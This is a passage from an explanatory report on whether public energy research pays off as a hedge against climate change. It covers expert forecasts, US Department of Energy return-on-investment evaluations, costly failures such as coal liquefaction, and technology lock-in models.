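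They discarded a portfolio only if some other portfolio was at least as good under all nine sets of beliefs and better under at least one. This left 16 portfolios under the $125 tax, 37 under the $50 tax and 56 with no policy. Four portfolios remained in all three cases, all with high budgets for solar power and electricity from biomass.

Surviving is a weak test, since a portfolio need only do well under a single set of beliefs. But under the $125 tax, one of these four portfolios has the lowest average cost when all nine sets are weighted equally, and another has the smallest maximum regret.

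One of the damage models, FUND, comes close to describing a mild future. In it, warming of less than 2.5°C brings net benefits, because crops grow faster with more carbon dioxide and people spend less on heating. All 16 portfolios that survived the $125 tax had high budgets for solar power and biomass, even though the tax kept warming below 2.5°C. This is probably because a country with a high carbon tax cuts its emissions anyway, so cheaper technology saves it money whether or not the warming would have done much harm.

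Nuclear research was more contentious. Nearly every weighting of the three panels supported a high budget under DICE, the model that Yohe and colleagues adapted, and a middle budget under the other two models. In DICE, each additional bit of warming at these temperatures does more harm. A high budget for nuclear research also costs more than five times as much as one for solar, so beliefs about damage matter more. As with the invented country's full programme, people have to resolve more of their disagreement before they can agree on the expensive option.

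Disagreement over biofuels and carbon capture was mainly between the panels. An earlier review by Laura Díaz Anadón, Erin Baker and Valentina Bosetti had made carbon capture and large-scale electricity storage priorities, according to the University of Cambridge announcement *Right research and development investments are 'good bets'* (2017). In the later study, most combinations of beliefs supported only a middle budget for carbon capture.

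Kanyako and colleagues present their results as a demonstration of the method. The expert surveys date from 2008 to 2014 and leave out wind power, which might otherwise have received some of solar's budget. The study also understates the value of research without a climate policy, because in that case it counts climate damage and research costs but not the savings from cheaper energy.

### A breakthrough at an unknown date

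These portfolios rely on estimates of what technology will cost in 2030. Some research, such as work on nuclear fusion, might succeed in ten years, in a hundred or never. In *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026) asked how much to spend on such research when the date of success is this uncertain.

In their model, a planner for the whole economy chooses how much carbon to emit and how much to invest in research and ordinary capital. The chance of a breakthrough in any year is proportional to the stock of knowledge built up by past research. A breakthrough makes fossil fuels unnecessary, and emissions stop.

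The planner may also distrust the model's probabilities. A cautious planner gives extra weight to bad outcomes, including a long wait for success. The table shows a simplified version in which the damage from warming is known.

| Planner's attitude | Median wait for a breakthrough, as the planner sees it | Research as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the probabilities | 33 years | 0.75% |
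| Cautious | 43 years | 1.5% |
| More cautious | 66 years | 2.8% |

The cautious planner spends more on research despite expecting to wait longer for a breakthrough. The longer wait makes research less attractive, but success is also worth more to a cautious planner because it would end greater worries about future emissions. This second effect is stronger over most of the range of caution. With extreme caution, the long wait matters more, and research spending falls back to about 1.6% of output.

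In the full version of the model, the planner doesn't know at first how harmful high temperatures will be and finds out as the world warms. Just before finding out, a planner who trusts the probabilities typically spends about 1.6% of output on research. Afterwards the median is 2.2%, but spending varies much more, from 0.6% or less in the lowest tenth of simulations to at least 3.3% in the highest tenth. So a planner who learns that the harm will be mild cuts research sharply but usually has some reason to continue it.

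In the same model, uncertainty about the technology raises research spending the most. At the start, a planner with no doubts spends 0.63% of output on research. Doubts about how strongly the climate responds to emissions leave that figure unchanged, doubts about damage raise it to 0.67%, and doubts about the technology nearly double it, to 1.23%.

Barnett and colleagues call their numbers illustrative, because their model is too simple to calibrate closely to real data. Even the planner with no doubts starts by spending more than ten times the share of output that governments in IEA countries now spend on energy research. That is partly because a single discovery in the model ends all emissions, which no real research programme is certain to achieve.

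### How good are the forecasts?

Justifying research doesn't require a precise forecast of warming, but it does require some idea of what the research will achieve, and past cost forecasts have been poor.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared past forecasts for six energy technologies with their actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts and others from simple models that extended past trends, either over time or as production grew. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. Both methods were too pessimistic, with middle forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

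The comparison covers few technologies and at most ten years, and the costs of energy technologies tend to move together. Elena Verdolini, one of the researchers, adds that nobody knows whether costs will keep falling faster than forecast (*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an announcement from the Italian climate research centre CMCC).

Experts can be overconfident, as their forecasts of wind power costs show. In 2015, researchers at Berkeley Lab, an American government laboratory, surveyed wind experts and asked for a low estimate of future costs, one that actual costs had only a 10% chance of falling below. Actual costs were below that estimate within about five years, according to *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions*. When the researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the experts expected future costs to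 be half what they had predicted in 2015, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021).

More recent cost forecasts have improved, but they still seem too high. In *Are we too pessimistic?*, Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues reviewed 40 studies of solar, wind and battery costs, with more than 150 scenarios. Most of the costs projected for 2050 were close to today's. For large solar farms in the United States, the projected construction cost in 2050 was 30% above the current one.

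Forecasters can make better use of experts by asking how complex a technology's design is and how much each project needs customising, rather than asking for a future cost. They can then look up how quickly similar technologies became cheaper. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites a test of this method on solar and wind power, in which 83–100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. But reasonable models can give very different forecasts from the same learning rate, as *The structure of technological learning* shows for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water.

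Technology has improved faster than experts expected, but that doesn't show that research is a better investment than they thought. The value of a research budget is the difference between what a technology costs with it and what it would have cost without it, and nobody can observe both. If solar power costs half of what experts forecast, research may have worked unusually well, or something else may have lowered the cost and left less for research to do. Kanyako and colleagues know of no method except expert elicitation that gives separate probabilities for different research budgets, so planners have to rely on it even though it did worse in the 2019 comparison.

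### Laboratories or factories?

Sceptics have a candidate for the something else. They argue that clean energy became cheap mainly because companies made and installed so much of it. Their main evidence is *Wright's law*, which holds that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

C = C₀ (Q/Q₀)^(−b)

Here Q is the total amount produced so far, Q₀ is the amount at the start and b measures how quickly the cost falls. CleanTechnica's *Wright’s Law & Moore’s Law Best Predict Technology Progress* (2013), an article on a trade news site, uses the law to argue against politicians who want governments to support technology only through research, and recommends stimulating demand as well. If most of the learning comes from production, the hedge costs more, because someone has to buy large quantities of equipment while it is still expensive.

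The evidence for Wright's law can't show that production was the cause. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies, and Wright's law gave the best forecasts. But a version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year however much companies produce, did nearly as well. Production tends to grow exponentially, and this makes the two laws almost impossible to tell apart. If cost falls at a steady rate *m* and cumulative production grows at a steady rate *g*, then:

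C = C₀ e^(−mt) and Q = Q₀ e^(gt), so C = C₀ (Q/Q₀)^(−m/g)

The last expression is Wright's law, with b equal to m/g. Suppose that laboratories alone make solar panels 14% cheaper every year, while cumulative production grows by 30% a year for unrelated reasons. An analyst would find that cost fell by about 33% with each doubling of production, and might attribute the whole decline to manufacturing. Lower costs can also increase production, since people buy more panels when they are cheaper.

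Research models can have the opposite flaw. The curve that Marangoni and colleagues used has nearly the same form as Wright's law, with knowledge in place of production. If experts expected battery costs to fall partly because factories would grow, the curve attributes that part of the fall to research too. This probably overstates the effect of research, and may be another reason the recommended budget was so large.

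The best reply to the sceptics is that companies can't mass-produce a technology that nobody has got to work. Governments began funding research on lithium-ion batteries in the 1970s, and the British government funded the first patent in 1981. The IEA credits later policies with creating the markets that drove further improvements. Governments also paid for nearly all the early work on new kinds of geothermal power from the 1970s to the 2010s, when private investors thought it too slow and risky. Private investors are only now starting to put in large sums.

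These histories show that public research came first, but not how long the technologies would have taken without it. They also suggest that research and deployment help at different stages. Gambhir (2021) points out that experience may lower costs at different rates as technologies mature, and that material shortages or physical limits may eventually stop costs from falling. A subsidy for buyers may lower costs more than further laboratory research would if companies already sell the technology in bulk. Research is the only hedge available for a technology that doesn't yet work, because there is no working product for a subsidy to help people buy.

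## Has past public energy research repaid its cost?

Past returns are another guide to what research might achieve, although estimating them also requires guessing what would have happened without it. American evaluators have made many such estimates, and most suggest that public energy research repaid its cost several times over. But a few successes produced most of the benefits, and some of the most expensive projects produced almost none.

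### What would have happened anyway?

Suppose a government spends $400 million developing a better refrigerator, which then saves households $100 million a year for 30 years. If nobody else would have developed it, the research produced savings of $3 billion, or 7.5 times its cost. If a manufacturer would have developed the same refrigerator five years later, the research produced only the first five years of savings, which is $500 million, or 1.25 times its cost.

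*Energy Research at DOE* (2001), a National Research Council review that Congress requested, usually credited the US Department of Energy with bringing a successful technology to market five years sooner than others would have, unless there was good reason to think that nobody else would have developed it. The review also compared each technology with the next-best alternative. For example, it would compare a new type of coal plant with the best modern coal or gas plant, not with the average plant already running. It didn't count new jobs as a benefit, because spending the same money on something else would also create jobs.

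Later evaluations rely more on expert judgement. Gallaher, Scott and colleagues (2017), in *Benefit-Cost Evaluation of U.S. Department of Energy Investment in HVAC, Water Heating*, studied the department's research on heating, cooling and household appliances. In 91 in-depth interviews, they asked people who knew the industry how the efficiency of products such as refrigerators would have changed without the research. They called this exercise "unavoidably subjective", but thought it better than assuming an answer themselves.

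A stronger test would compare companies that narrowly won a research grant with companies that narrowly missed one, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. This would show how a grant affected the companies that applied, but it would tend to miss the benefits to rivals who copied the winners. It also wouldn't work for a national laboratory that has spent 40 years on one technology, because there is no losing applicant to compare it with.

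### Seven evaluations

*Summary of Seven Economic Return-on-Investment Impact Evaluation Studies across Five Offices* (January 2025), by the department's Jeff Dowd, compiles evaluations of research by the department's Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy. The table gives costs and benefits in billions of undiscounted 2024 dollars. The benefit-cost ratio is total benefits divided by total costs, both discounted to the same year.

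| Research | Years | Cost | Benefits | Ratio at 3% | Ratio at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 1976–2008 | 5.4 | 27.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Batteries for hybrid and electric vehicles | 1976–2012 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Insulation and airtightness of homes | 1994–2015 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Wind power | 1976–2017 | 3.8 | 148.1 | 18 | 6 |
| Combustion engines, mainly diesel | 1986–2008 | 1.4 | 102.6 | 66 | 53 |
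| Heating, cooling and appliances | 1976–2015 | 1.0 | 293.5 | 164 | 74 |
| Geothermal energy | 1976–2008 | 0.2 | 57.8 | 197 | 126 |
| Total | | 13.6 | 638.2 | | |

The evaluators counted the health benefits of cleaner air and savings on energy, but gave no monetary value to avoided climate damage. On these figures, all seven programmes would therefore have been worth funding even if climate change proved harmless.

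The geothermal ratio of 126 is misleading, however. It compares the benefits of four selected technologies with the cost of those four alone, which was 3.8% of the geothermal programme's spending. The underlying evaluation (Department of Energy, 2015) also compares the same benefits with the cost of the whole programme, which gives a ratio of 4.9.

Nearly 97% of the economic benefits came from one of the four technologies, a drill bit with cutting surfaces made of synthetic diamond. The department wanted it for the hard rock around geothermal wells, but oil and gas companies also adopted it, and by 2006 they used such bits for about 60% of the distance they drilled worldwide. The other three technologies produced benefits worth less than a quarter of the programme's cost. The savings from cheaper drilling are real, but making oil and gas cheaper to produce fits poorly with the purpose of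 a hedge against climate change.

Solar panels and batteries are now central to most plans for cutting emissions, but they have the lowest ratios in the table, probably because the evaluators stopped counting benefits too soon. The solar evaluation includes no benefits after 2008, even from panels already installed, and the battery evaluation includes only vehicles sold by 2012. Both technologies have since become far cheaper and more widely used. A new evaluation would include much larger benefits, but evaluators would also have to decide how much of the fall in cost to attribute to manufacturing rather than research.

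The low ratios also mean that hidden costs could more easily outweigh the benefits. If each dollar of public research cost society four dollars by displacing other research, as Marangoni and colleagues assumed, the solar and battery programmes would have lost money at a discount rate of 7%.

### Did the evaluators only look at winners?

Dowd explains that the office chose to evaluate portfolios that seemed to have had significant, measurable successes and for which there was enough data. The seven evaluations cover about 24% of the $59 billion that the office spent on research from 1976 to 2017. Gretchen Jordan of Sandia National Laboratories, who managed the geothermal evaluation, listed the aims of the evaluations that the office began in 2009. The first was to demonstrate to investors that its programmes were "Worth It".

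It is reasonable for evaluators to study only the successful projects if they compare the benefits with the cost of all the projects, including the failures. Nobody can tell in advance which projects will succeed, and a few usually produce most of the returns. Gallaher and colleagues cite a study of eight sets of inventions from companies and universities, in which the most valuable tenth of each set captured between 48% and 93% of its returns.

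Dowd makes the same argument for the whole office. Even if the unevaluated research had produced nothing, the benefits of the rest would exceed the office's total spending. At a 7% discount rate, the seven evaluations show net benefits of $89.6 billion, against total spending of $59 billion.

This comparison is stricter than necessary because Dowd discounted the benefits but not the $59 billion. If the office had spent the money evenly over the 42 years, its discounted value would be about $20 billion. The reported ratios imply discounted benefits of roughly $96 billion before subtracting costs. So even if the evaluators had overstated the benefits almost fivefold, the office as a whole would not have lost money.

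The result depends on very few programmes, though. Research on heating, cooling and appliances supplies about 46% of the undiscounted benefits. Without it, the discounted total falls from $96 billion to about $63 billion. Excluding engine research as well reduces the total to about $29 billion. Excluding geothermal research too leaves about $17 billion from the remaining four programmes, which is less than the office's discounted spending.

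Dowd's reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that the office wasted its budget. It is much less useful to a minister deciding whether to spend another billion, because that decision depends on what the extra research would produce, and the best projects of the past 40 years already had funding.

### Who deserves the credit?

The largest benefits in the table are among the hardest to attribute. Gallaher and colleagues estimated a ratio between 34 and 116 for heating, cooling and appliance research, and the 74 in the table is their middle estimate. They counted benefits from only three lines of work: oil burners, refrigerators, and heat pumps and air conditioners.

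The work on oil burners lasted from 1979 to 1981. The department tested how much fuel an existing efficient burner saved and whether it was safe to fit to old boilers, then publicised the results and helped to train technicians. Much of this wasn't research in the usual sense. Gallaher and colleagues estimate that as many homes would have had the burner by 2010 anyway, so they credit the programme only with earlier adoption.

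For refrigerators and air conditioners, the government was also setting minimum efficiency standards. The experts agreed unanimously that the research and the standards reinforced each other. The research helped officials decide how strict a standard could be, and the standards made manufacturers use the results. Gallaher and colleagues tried to separate their effects but acknowledged that the research would have achieved less without the standards. The costs in the ratio include only the research.

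Even so, if the research deserved only a tenth of the credit that the experts gave it, the lowest estimate of the ratio would still be 3.4. Under the same assumption, a programme with a ratio of 2 would have a ratio of only 0.2 and would not have repaid its cost.

### Wind research from 1976 to 2017

Wind power is a better example for clean energy because it burns no fuel and its evaluation covers all of the department's wind research. *Evaluating the economic return to public wind energy research and development* (2020) compares 42 years of federal spending with the benefits from American wind farms built over the same period. It includes the electricity those farms will produce during the rest of their working lives, which end as late as 2042 according to Dowd's summary.

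At a discount rate of 3%, the benefits were 18 times the cost. Other methods and assumptions gave ratios between 7 and 21. The discount rate can matter even more because the research took decades to pay off. A dollar of benefits 30 years after the spending is worth 41 cents at 3% but 13 cents at 7%. The ratio falls to 6 at 7% and rises to about 39 without discounting. The benefits would equal the costs at a rate of 15.4%.

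If research caused only half of the benefits credited to it, the ratio halves. The table shows how attribution combines with the previous factor.

| Share of the credited benefits that research really caused | No discounting | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 18 | 6 |
| Half | 19 | 9 | 3 |
| A quarter | 10 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| A tenth | 4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

At a 7% discount rate, wind research paid for itself if at least a sixth of the benefits credited to it were really due to it. At 3%, about one eighteenth would have been enough. Someone who thinks wind power became cheap mainly because companies built so many turbines could therefore accept most of the evaluation's figures and still conclude that the research was worthwhile, unless they also insisted on a high discount rate.

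A fair objection is that the ratio leaves out what it cost to get the turbines built. American wind farms received tax credits for many years, and research that makes turbines cheaper saves nothing until somebody buys one. The ratio is best read as the return on research in a country that also subsidised early wind farms.

The evaluation estimates that 1,510 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions were avoided, but does not give them a monetary value. At $38 a tonne, roughly the value the US government used when Fowlie and colleagues studied home insulation, they would be worth about $57 billion before discounting. That would raise the benefits by about half. Each tonne avoided would be worth more if climate change proved severe.

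### Research that nobody has used yet

A hedge may be worth having even if nobody ever uses it, but most of these evaluations cannot count that value. The National Research Council committee tried to address this by sorting benefits into three kinds. Realised benefits come from finished technologies that are worth buying under present conditions. Option benefits come from finished technologies that would become worth buying only if prices or policies changed. Knowledge benefits are everything else, including what engineers learn from failed projects.

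Suppose research in the previous section's hypothetical country made clean electricity cheaper, but still more expensive than electricity from fossil fuels. If warming turned out to be mild, the research would have no realised benefits. It would still have an option benefit, because the country could have used the clean electricity if warming had been severe.

The committee put dollar values on realised benefits but described most option and knowledge benefits only in words. The table shows the committee's estimates of realised economic benefits in billions of 1999 dollars.

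| Research programmes | Cost | Realised economic benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency, 1978–2000 | 7 | 30 |
| Fossil fuels, 1978–1986 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Fossil fuels, 1986–2000 | 4.5 | 7.4 |

Most of the $30 billion came from three fairly modest projects on buildings. The committee also estimated environmental benefits of $60 billion to $90 billion for the two areas together, mostly from one programme that reduced nitrogen oxide pollution from power plants.

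These results agree with the later evaluations but are not fully independent of them, since both count efficient refrigerators, for example, as a success. The committee was less confident about attribution, and in most cases it found no reliable way to work out the department's share of the credit. It also found that the department had overstated the benefits of heat-reflecting windows by failing to compare them with the next-best technology.

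Option benefits can also become an excuse, because a department can describe almost any unwanted technology as an option for the future. The committee itself listed option benefits for one of the most expensive failures it studied.

### When research stops being cheap

After the oil crises of the 1970s, the American government wanted to make liquid fuel from coal. From 1978 to 1981, over 73% of the Department of Energy's fossil-fuel research budget went to making liquid fuels and gas from coal and oil shale. One method, direct liquefaction, mixes coal with a solvent and adds hydrogen at high temperature and pressure. *Case Studies for the Fossil Energy Program*, an appendix to the 2001 review, gives the costs in 1999 dollars.

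| Stage | Department's spending | Per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large demonstration plants, 1978–1982 | $2,035 million | $407 million | Plants worked, but one process made fuel at about $65 a barrel |
| Smaller-scale research, 1983–1999 | $267 million | $16 million | Estimated cost fell by about half |

Companies contributed another $1.15 billion over the two stages. Nobody had built a commercial plant in the United States by the time of the review, so the realised economic benefits were zero. The committee thought companies would not build one unless oil cost at least $45 a barrel.

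Direct liquefaction was a hedge against oil remaining scarce and expensive, but oil prices fell. That alone doesn't make the spending a mistake, just as fire insurance isn't a mistake if the house never burns down. However, the government could probably have bought similar protection for much less. The money spent on the demonstration plants could have funded the smaller-scale research, at $16 million a year, for more than a century.

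The comparison slightly overstates what the later research achieved on its own, because the big plants had exposed problems, such as corrosion, that the researchers then solved. Even so, the committee concluded that government and industry had chosen technologies for major demonstrations before they understood them well. One reason was that no suitable long-term research programme existed when the crisis began, so there was little to build on when politicians suddenly wanted results. This supports funding steady research before a problem looks urgent.

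The contract terms made things worse. In some early projects, the government paid for the design and even the first construction, and companies had to contribute only if they later chose to go ahead. According to the National Research Council review, some companies therefore took part without any commitment to selling the technology. The department later required companies to pay a share throughout, typically about 20% for early research and sometimes 50% or more for demonstrations. The later fossil-fuel programmes returned more than they cost, although they also differed from the earlier ones in other ways.

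Research can also become expensive because nobody stops it. The department spent $1.02 billion on magnetohydrodynamics, a way to generate electricity by passing very hot, electrically charged gas through a magnetic field. Congress provided nearly 45% of that money between 1982 and 1993, although the department asked for funds for the programme only once in those years. The programme produced no direct benefits and little useful knowledge.

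The National Research Council committee recommended setting technical targets at the start of each demonstration project and using them to decide whether to continue. Targets alone would not have ended the magnetohydrodynamics programme, because Congress kept funding it after the department tried to stop it. The committee thought a public review by outside experts might have made it politically harder for Congress to do so.

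## Can a small investment lock in a poor choice?

Funding magnetohydrodynamics wasted a lot of public money, but it did little lasting harm because nobody went on to build the plants. A small investment can do more damage if it changes what others build. An early subsidy may give one technology a lead that a better one can't overcome. A government can also lock itself in by starting with its cheapest measures and leaving too little time for slow ones.

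### How an early lead can decide a market

Many technologies improve as more people use them. Engineers learn from each new plant, suppliers set up nearby, and trained staff become easier to find. Economists call this *increasing returns to adoption*. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), W. Brian Arthur showed that it can lead a market to settle on a technology that is not the best available.

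In Arthur's model, customers arrive one at a time and choose between two new technologies, A and B. Half of them (type R) naturally prefer A and the other half (type S) prefer B, but they arrive in random order. What a technology is worth to a customer is:

value = a + r × n

Here *a* is what a technology would be worth to a customer if nobody else had it, *n* is the number of people who have already adopted it, and *r* is how much each of them adds to its value. Suppose *a* is 15 for the technology a customer prefers and 10 for the other, and *r* is 2. The table shows eight customers.

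| Customer | Type | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 15 | 10 | A | 1 |
| 2 | R | 17 | 10 | A | 2 |
| 3 | S | 14 | 15 | B | 1 |
| 4 | R | 19 | 12 | A | 2 |
| 5 | R | 21 | 12 | A | 3 |
| 6 | S | 18 | 17 | A | 4 |
| 7 | S | 20 | 17 | A | 5 |
| 8 | S | 22 | 17 | A | 6 |

A lead of three is worth 6, which outweighs a customer's natural preference of 5. Once A has that lead, every later customer chooses A. If the same eight people arrive in reverse order, the first three choose B and so do the other five.

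Before anyone adopts either technology, each has an even chance of winning. If the government buys one unit of A first, A's chance rises to two thirds. Two purchases raise it to five sixths, and three make A certain to win.

The market can also settle on the worse technology. If each adopter added 2.5 to the value of B instead of 2, the eight customers in the table would make the same choices. But after more than ten adoptions, even people who naturally prefer A would be better off if everyone had chosen B. They could not know this, because only one person would have tried B.

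Correcting the mistake later is expensive. With the original figures, a ninth customer of type S would need a subsidy of more than 7 to choose B, and that amount grows by 2 with each further sale of A. Arthur (1983) warned in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the model, that small subsidies can't revive the losing technology and large ones may drive out the winner. In simulations for the economist Robin Cowan's doctoral thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, markets with stronger learning tended to lock in sooner and were more likely to lock in an inferior technology.

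In this simplified model, customers can't wait for a technology to improve, and nobody owns or promotes either technology. If the improvements level off, both technologies may survive. Arthur expected most ways of generating electricity to share the market, because each eventually runs short of something, such as good dam sites for hydroelectric power. Lock-in therefore seems more likely between rival designs of one technology, such as nuclear reactors, than between wind and solar power.

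### The light-water reactor

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to cool its fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use heavy water, or a gas for cooling and graphite to slow the neutrons. Light-water reactors dominate the world market, although Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, treats them as inferior to other designs. Cowan attributes their dominance to the US Navy, which adopted the design early and spent heavily on developing it.

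The Navy wanted a reactor that would fit inside a submarine and had no particular reason to look for the cheapest way to supply a city. But when power companies became interested, light water was the design American engineers knew best. The first customer was a Pittsburgh utility, the Duquesne Light Company, which wanted a way around the city's new limits on smoke. According to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, Duquesne bought a modified naval reactor of 60 megawatts, enough for a city of 100,000 people at the time, and the Atomic Energy Commission paid most of the cost. The plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

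The American government then helped finance American-designed reactors in Europe. In the 1960s, the manufacturers sold complete light-water plants at fixed prices and lost money on them. Each sale added experience that made the next one easier.

Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* notes that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate. It attributes the success of light-water reactors largely to factors outside the technology.

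It is much harder to show that a better design lost. Light water's decades of operating experience may make it look better than it is, but a rival that few people have built may look better on paper because nobody has yet found its faults. Britain supported gas-cooled reactors for decades and then chose light water for its Sizewell B plant. Light water may have been the better design all along, or Britain may have wanted to benefit from other countries' experience with it, as Arthur's model would predict.

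### How common is lock-in?

The standard examples of lock-in come from consumer products. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* cites the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS video recorder as inferior products that won. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, argue that such stories conflate several different claims.

Some early choices persist but do no harm, such as which side of the road a country drives on. Sometimes people regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew, but switching now would cost more than it is worth. Liebowitz and Margolis count a choice as an economic error only if people could have known better and could have done something about it. They doubt that this happens often, because whoever owns a better product can usually profit by persuading people to switch, perhaps by selling cheaply to the first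 few customers. Arthur's model rules this out by assuming that nobody owns the technologies. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) later concluded that claims of lock-in to inferior products had no empirical support in private markets.

This is a strong objection to treating every dominant technology as an accident. It is less reassuring about public spending, because Margolis and Liebowitz add that less is known about lock-in outside markets, and governments paid for much of the early work on reactors. Margolis and Liebowitz's test is also stricter than the one a planner needs, because a decision can lead to large regret even if nobody could have known better.

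The history of railway gauges (the distance between the rails) supports a middle position. A railway gains from using the same gauge as its neighbours, as the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* explains, so an early choice can spread. Klein (2010), in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*, quotes a review of Douglas Puffert's book on the subject. The reviewer thought the evidence ruled out perfect foresight, but that railway builders still understood the value of an early lead and tried to lock in the gauge they preferred. A company that receives early public money for its own design has the same incentive to lock it in.

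### When the cheapest measures come first

Lock-in can also happen when technologies don't compete with each other. Governments often compare measures for cutting emissions on a *marginal abatement cost curve*, a chart that ranks the measures from cheapest to most expensive per tonne and shows how much each could cut. The obvious way to use it is to start with the cheapest measure and keep adding the next cheapest until they meet the target.

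Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte (2013), in *Marginal abatement cost curves and the optimal timing of mitigation measures*, show how a small investment can lock in a poor choice. They imagine an economy that emits 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and has two ways to cut emissions, a cheap measure, such as changing the fuel that buildings use, and one that makes deeper cuts, such as renovating the buildings.

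| | Cheap measure | Deep measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per tonne avoided | $30 | $60 |
| Largest possible cut, billion tonnes a year | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Fastest growth in the cut, million tonnes a year, each year | 60 | 50 |
| Time to reach the largest cut | 25 years | 70 years |

The government wants to cut annual emissions by 0.75 billion tonnes by 2020 and by 3.75 billion by 2050. The cheap measure can supply at most 1.5 billion of the 2050 cut, so the deep one has to supply the other 2.25 billion. The deep measure's annual cut can grow by 50 million tonnes each year, so reaching 2.25 billion takes 45 years and work has to begin in 2006.

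If the government relies on the cheap measure until 2020 and only then starts the deep one, the deep measure reaches 1.5 billion tonnes by 2050. That brings the total to 3 billion, and the government cannot meet the target however much it spends. It could not see this problem in the 2020 emissions figures, because they are the same under both plans.

Starting the deep measure early is an expensive hedge, though. The best plan for meeting both the 2020 and 2050 targets costs $112 billion by 2020, while the best plan for the 2020 target alone costs $28 billion. If the government later drops the 2050 target because the problem proves mild, it will have spent $84 billion more than it needed to.

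The order of the measures also depends on how the government defines its target. In this example, it should start the deep measure 20 years before the cheap one, because only emissions in the target years count. Warming depends more closely on total emissions over time. When Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte replaced the 2050 target with a cumulative limit that allowed the same total emissions, the cheap measure came first. The deep one still had to start in 2023, four years before the cheap one reached its maximum, and the whole programme cost $390 billion instead of $630 billion. More generally, slow measures should start before the cheap ones reach their maximum.

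The figures are illustrative, and the model has a fixed speed limit for each measure. In reality a government can usually go faster by paying more. Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte (2017), in *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense*, allow for this and still favour large early investments. In a column for VoxEU, they explain that it can make sense to spend $21 a tonne on transport while emissions cuts in buildings are still available at $12, because changing transport gradually avoids a more expensive rush later. The World Bank's *What you need to know about abatement costs and decarbonisation* (2023) applies the same reasoning to a country that wants to be carbon neutral by 2050. If the country put off renovating its buildings until 2040 because the work is expensive, it could not realistically renovate them all in the ten years left.

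Research helps with this problem only if it removes the right obstacle. In the example, halving the cost of the deep measure would not help a government that started it in 2021 meet the 2050 target, because the measure would still take too long to introduce. If research had made the measure 50% faster to introduce by 2021, the government would barely meet the target. If it had made it 25% faster, the government would miss by about 0.4 billion tonnes a year. Laboratory research may not shorten some delays, such as those caused by a shortage of trained builders or the long life of existing equipment.

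### A factory site that can use either fuel

A company that has to buy equipment before it knows future prices can try to keep its choices open. In *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (November 2026), Hendrik Schricker and colleagues studied how well this works by modelling investments from 2025 to 2045 at an industrial site in Germany that needs electricity, steam, heating and cooling.

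They used seven forecasts of the prices of electricity, natural gas, hydrogen and carbon permits. The permit price in 2045, for example, ranged from €74 to €700 a tonne. For each forecast they found the cheapest plan, then worked out what that plan would cost under each of the other forecasts. They also found the plan with the smallest worst-case regret across all seven.

The hedged plan cost at most 2.2% more than the cheapest plan for the prices that occurred. Plans built on a single forecast cost between 6.1% and 30.9% more in their worst cases. The highest figure came from a plan built on a forecast that permits would cost about €120 in 2045, in a future where they cost €700.

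The single-forecast plans did badly because each one committed the site to one fuel. Five kept natural gas and never connected to the hydrogen network, while two switched to hydrogen and gave up the gas connection. Under the hedged plan, the site buys boilers in 2030 that can burn either fuel, runs them on gas at first, connects to the hydrogen network in 2040 and keeps the gas connection. This assumes that a hydrogen network will be available from 2035. If the network is never built, the site will have paid for the option to burn hydrogen but won't be able to use it.

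Schricker and colleagues then measured how much each decision narrows the others. They allowed a worst-case regret of 2.5% and found the range of sizes that each type of equipment could have in each year without exceeding it. Next they fixed one decision and measured the ranges again. Suppose the battery could be anywhere from 0 to 10 megawatt-hours before the site chose its solar panels, and from 2 to 8 afterwards. The battery has kept 60% of its range. The average of this percentage over all the other decisions is the *conditional range*:

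R = average of (range left after fixing the decision ÷ original range)

A value of 100% means that the decision leaves every other choice open. The table gives the median values.

| Worst-case regret allowed | All decisions | Decisions that add spare capacity | Other decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 73% | 58% | 87% |
| 10% | 96% | 94% | 97% |

Spare capacity here means equipment that the site installs in addition to other equipment and mostly leaves idle. It narrowed choices the most, although one might expect it to keep them open. This is probably because money is tight, as the hedged plan already uses 2.2 points of the 2.5% allowance. An electric boiler that replaces a gas boiler saves part of its own cost, whereas an idle one leaves less of the allowance for everything else. With an allowance of 10%, there is enough for both, and the difference almost disappears.

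This is a milder problem than the one in Arthur's model, since a site with a larger budget could avoid it. The site model also leaves out equipment failures, so a boiler sensibly kept for emergencies counts as spare. And it fixes all investments in advance, although a real company could revise them. In the Swiss study, leaving post-2035 decisions open removed much of the regret.

In every plan within the 2.5% limit, the site signs contracts for a large share of the available renewable electricity in 2025, and from 2030 it has its own renewable generation, heat storage and electric heating and cooling. A company could make these investments without first settling the argument about hydrogen.

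### Does research widen the choice?

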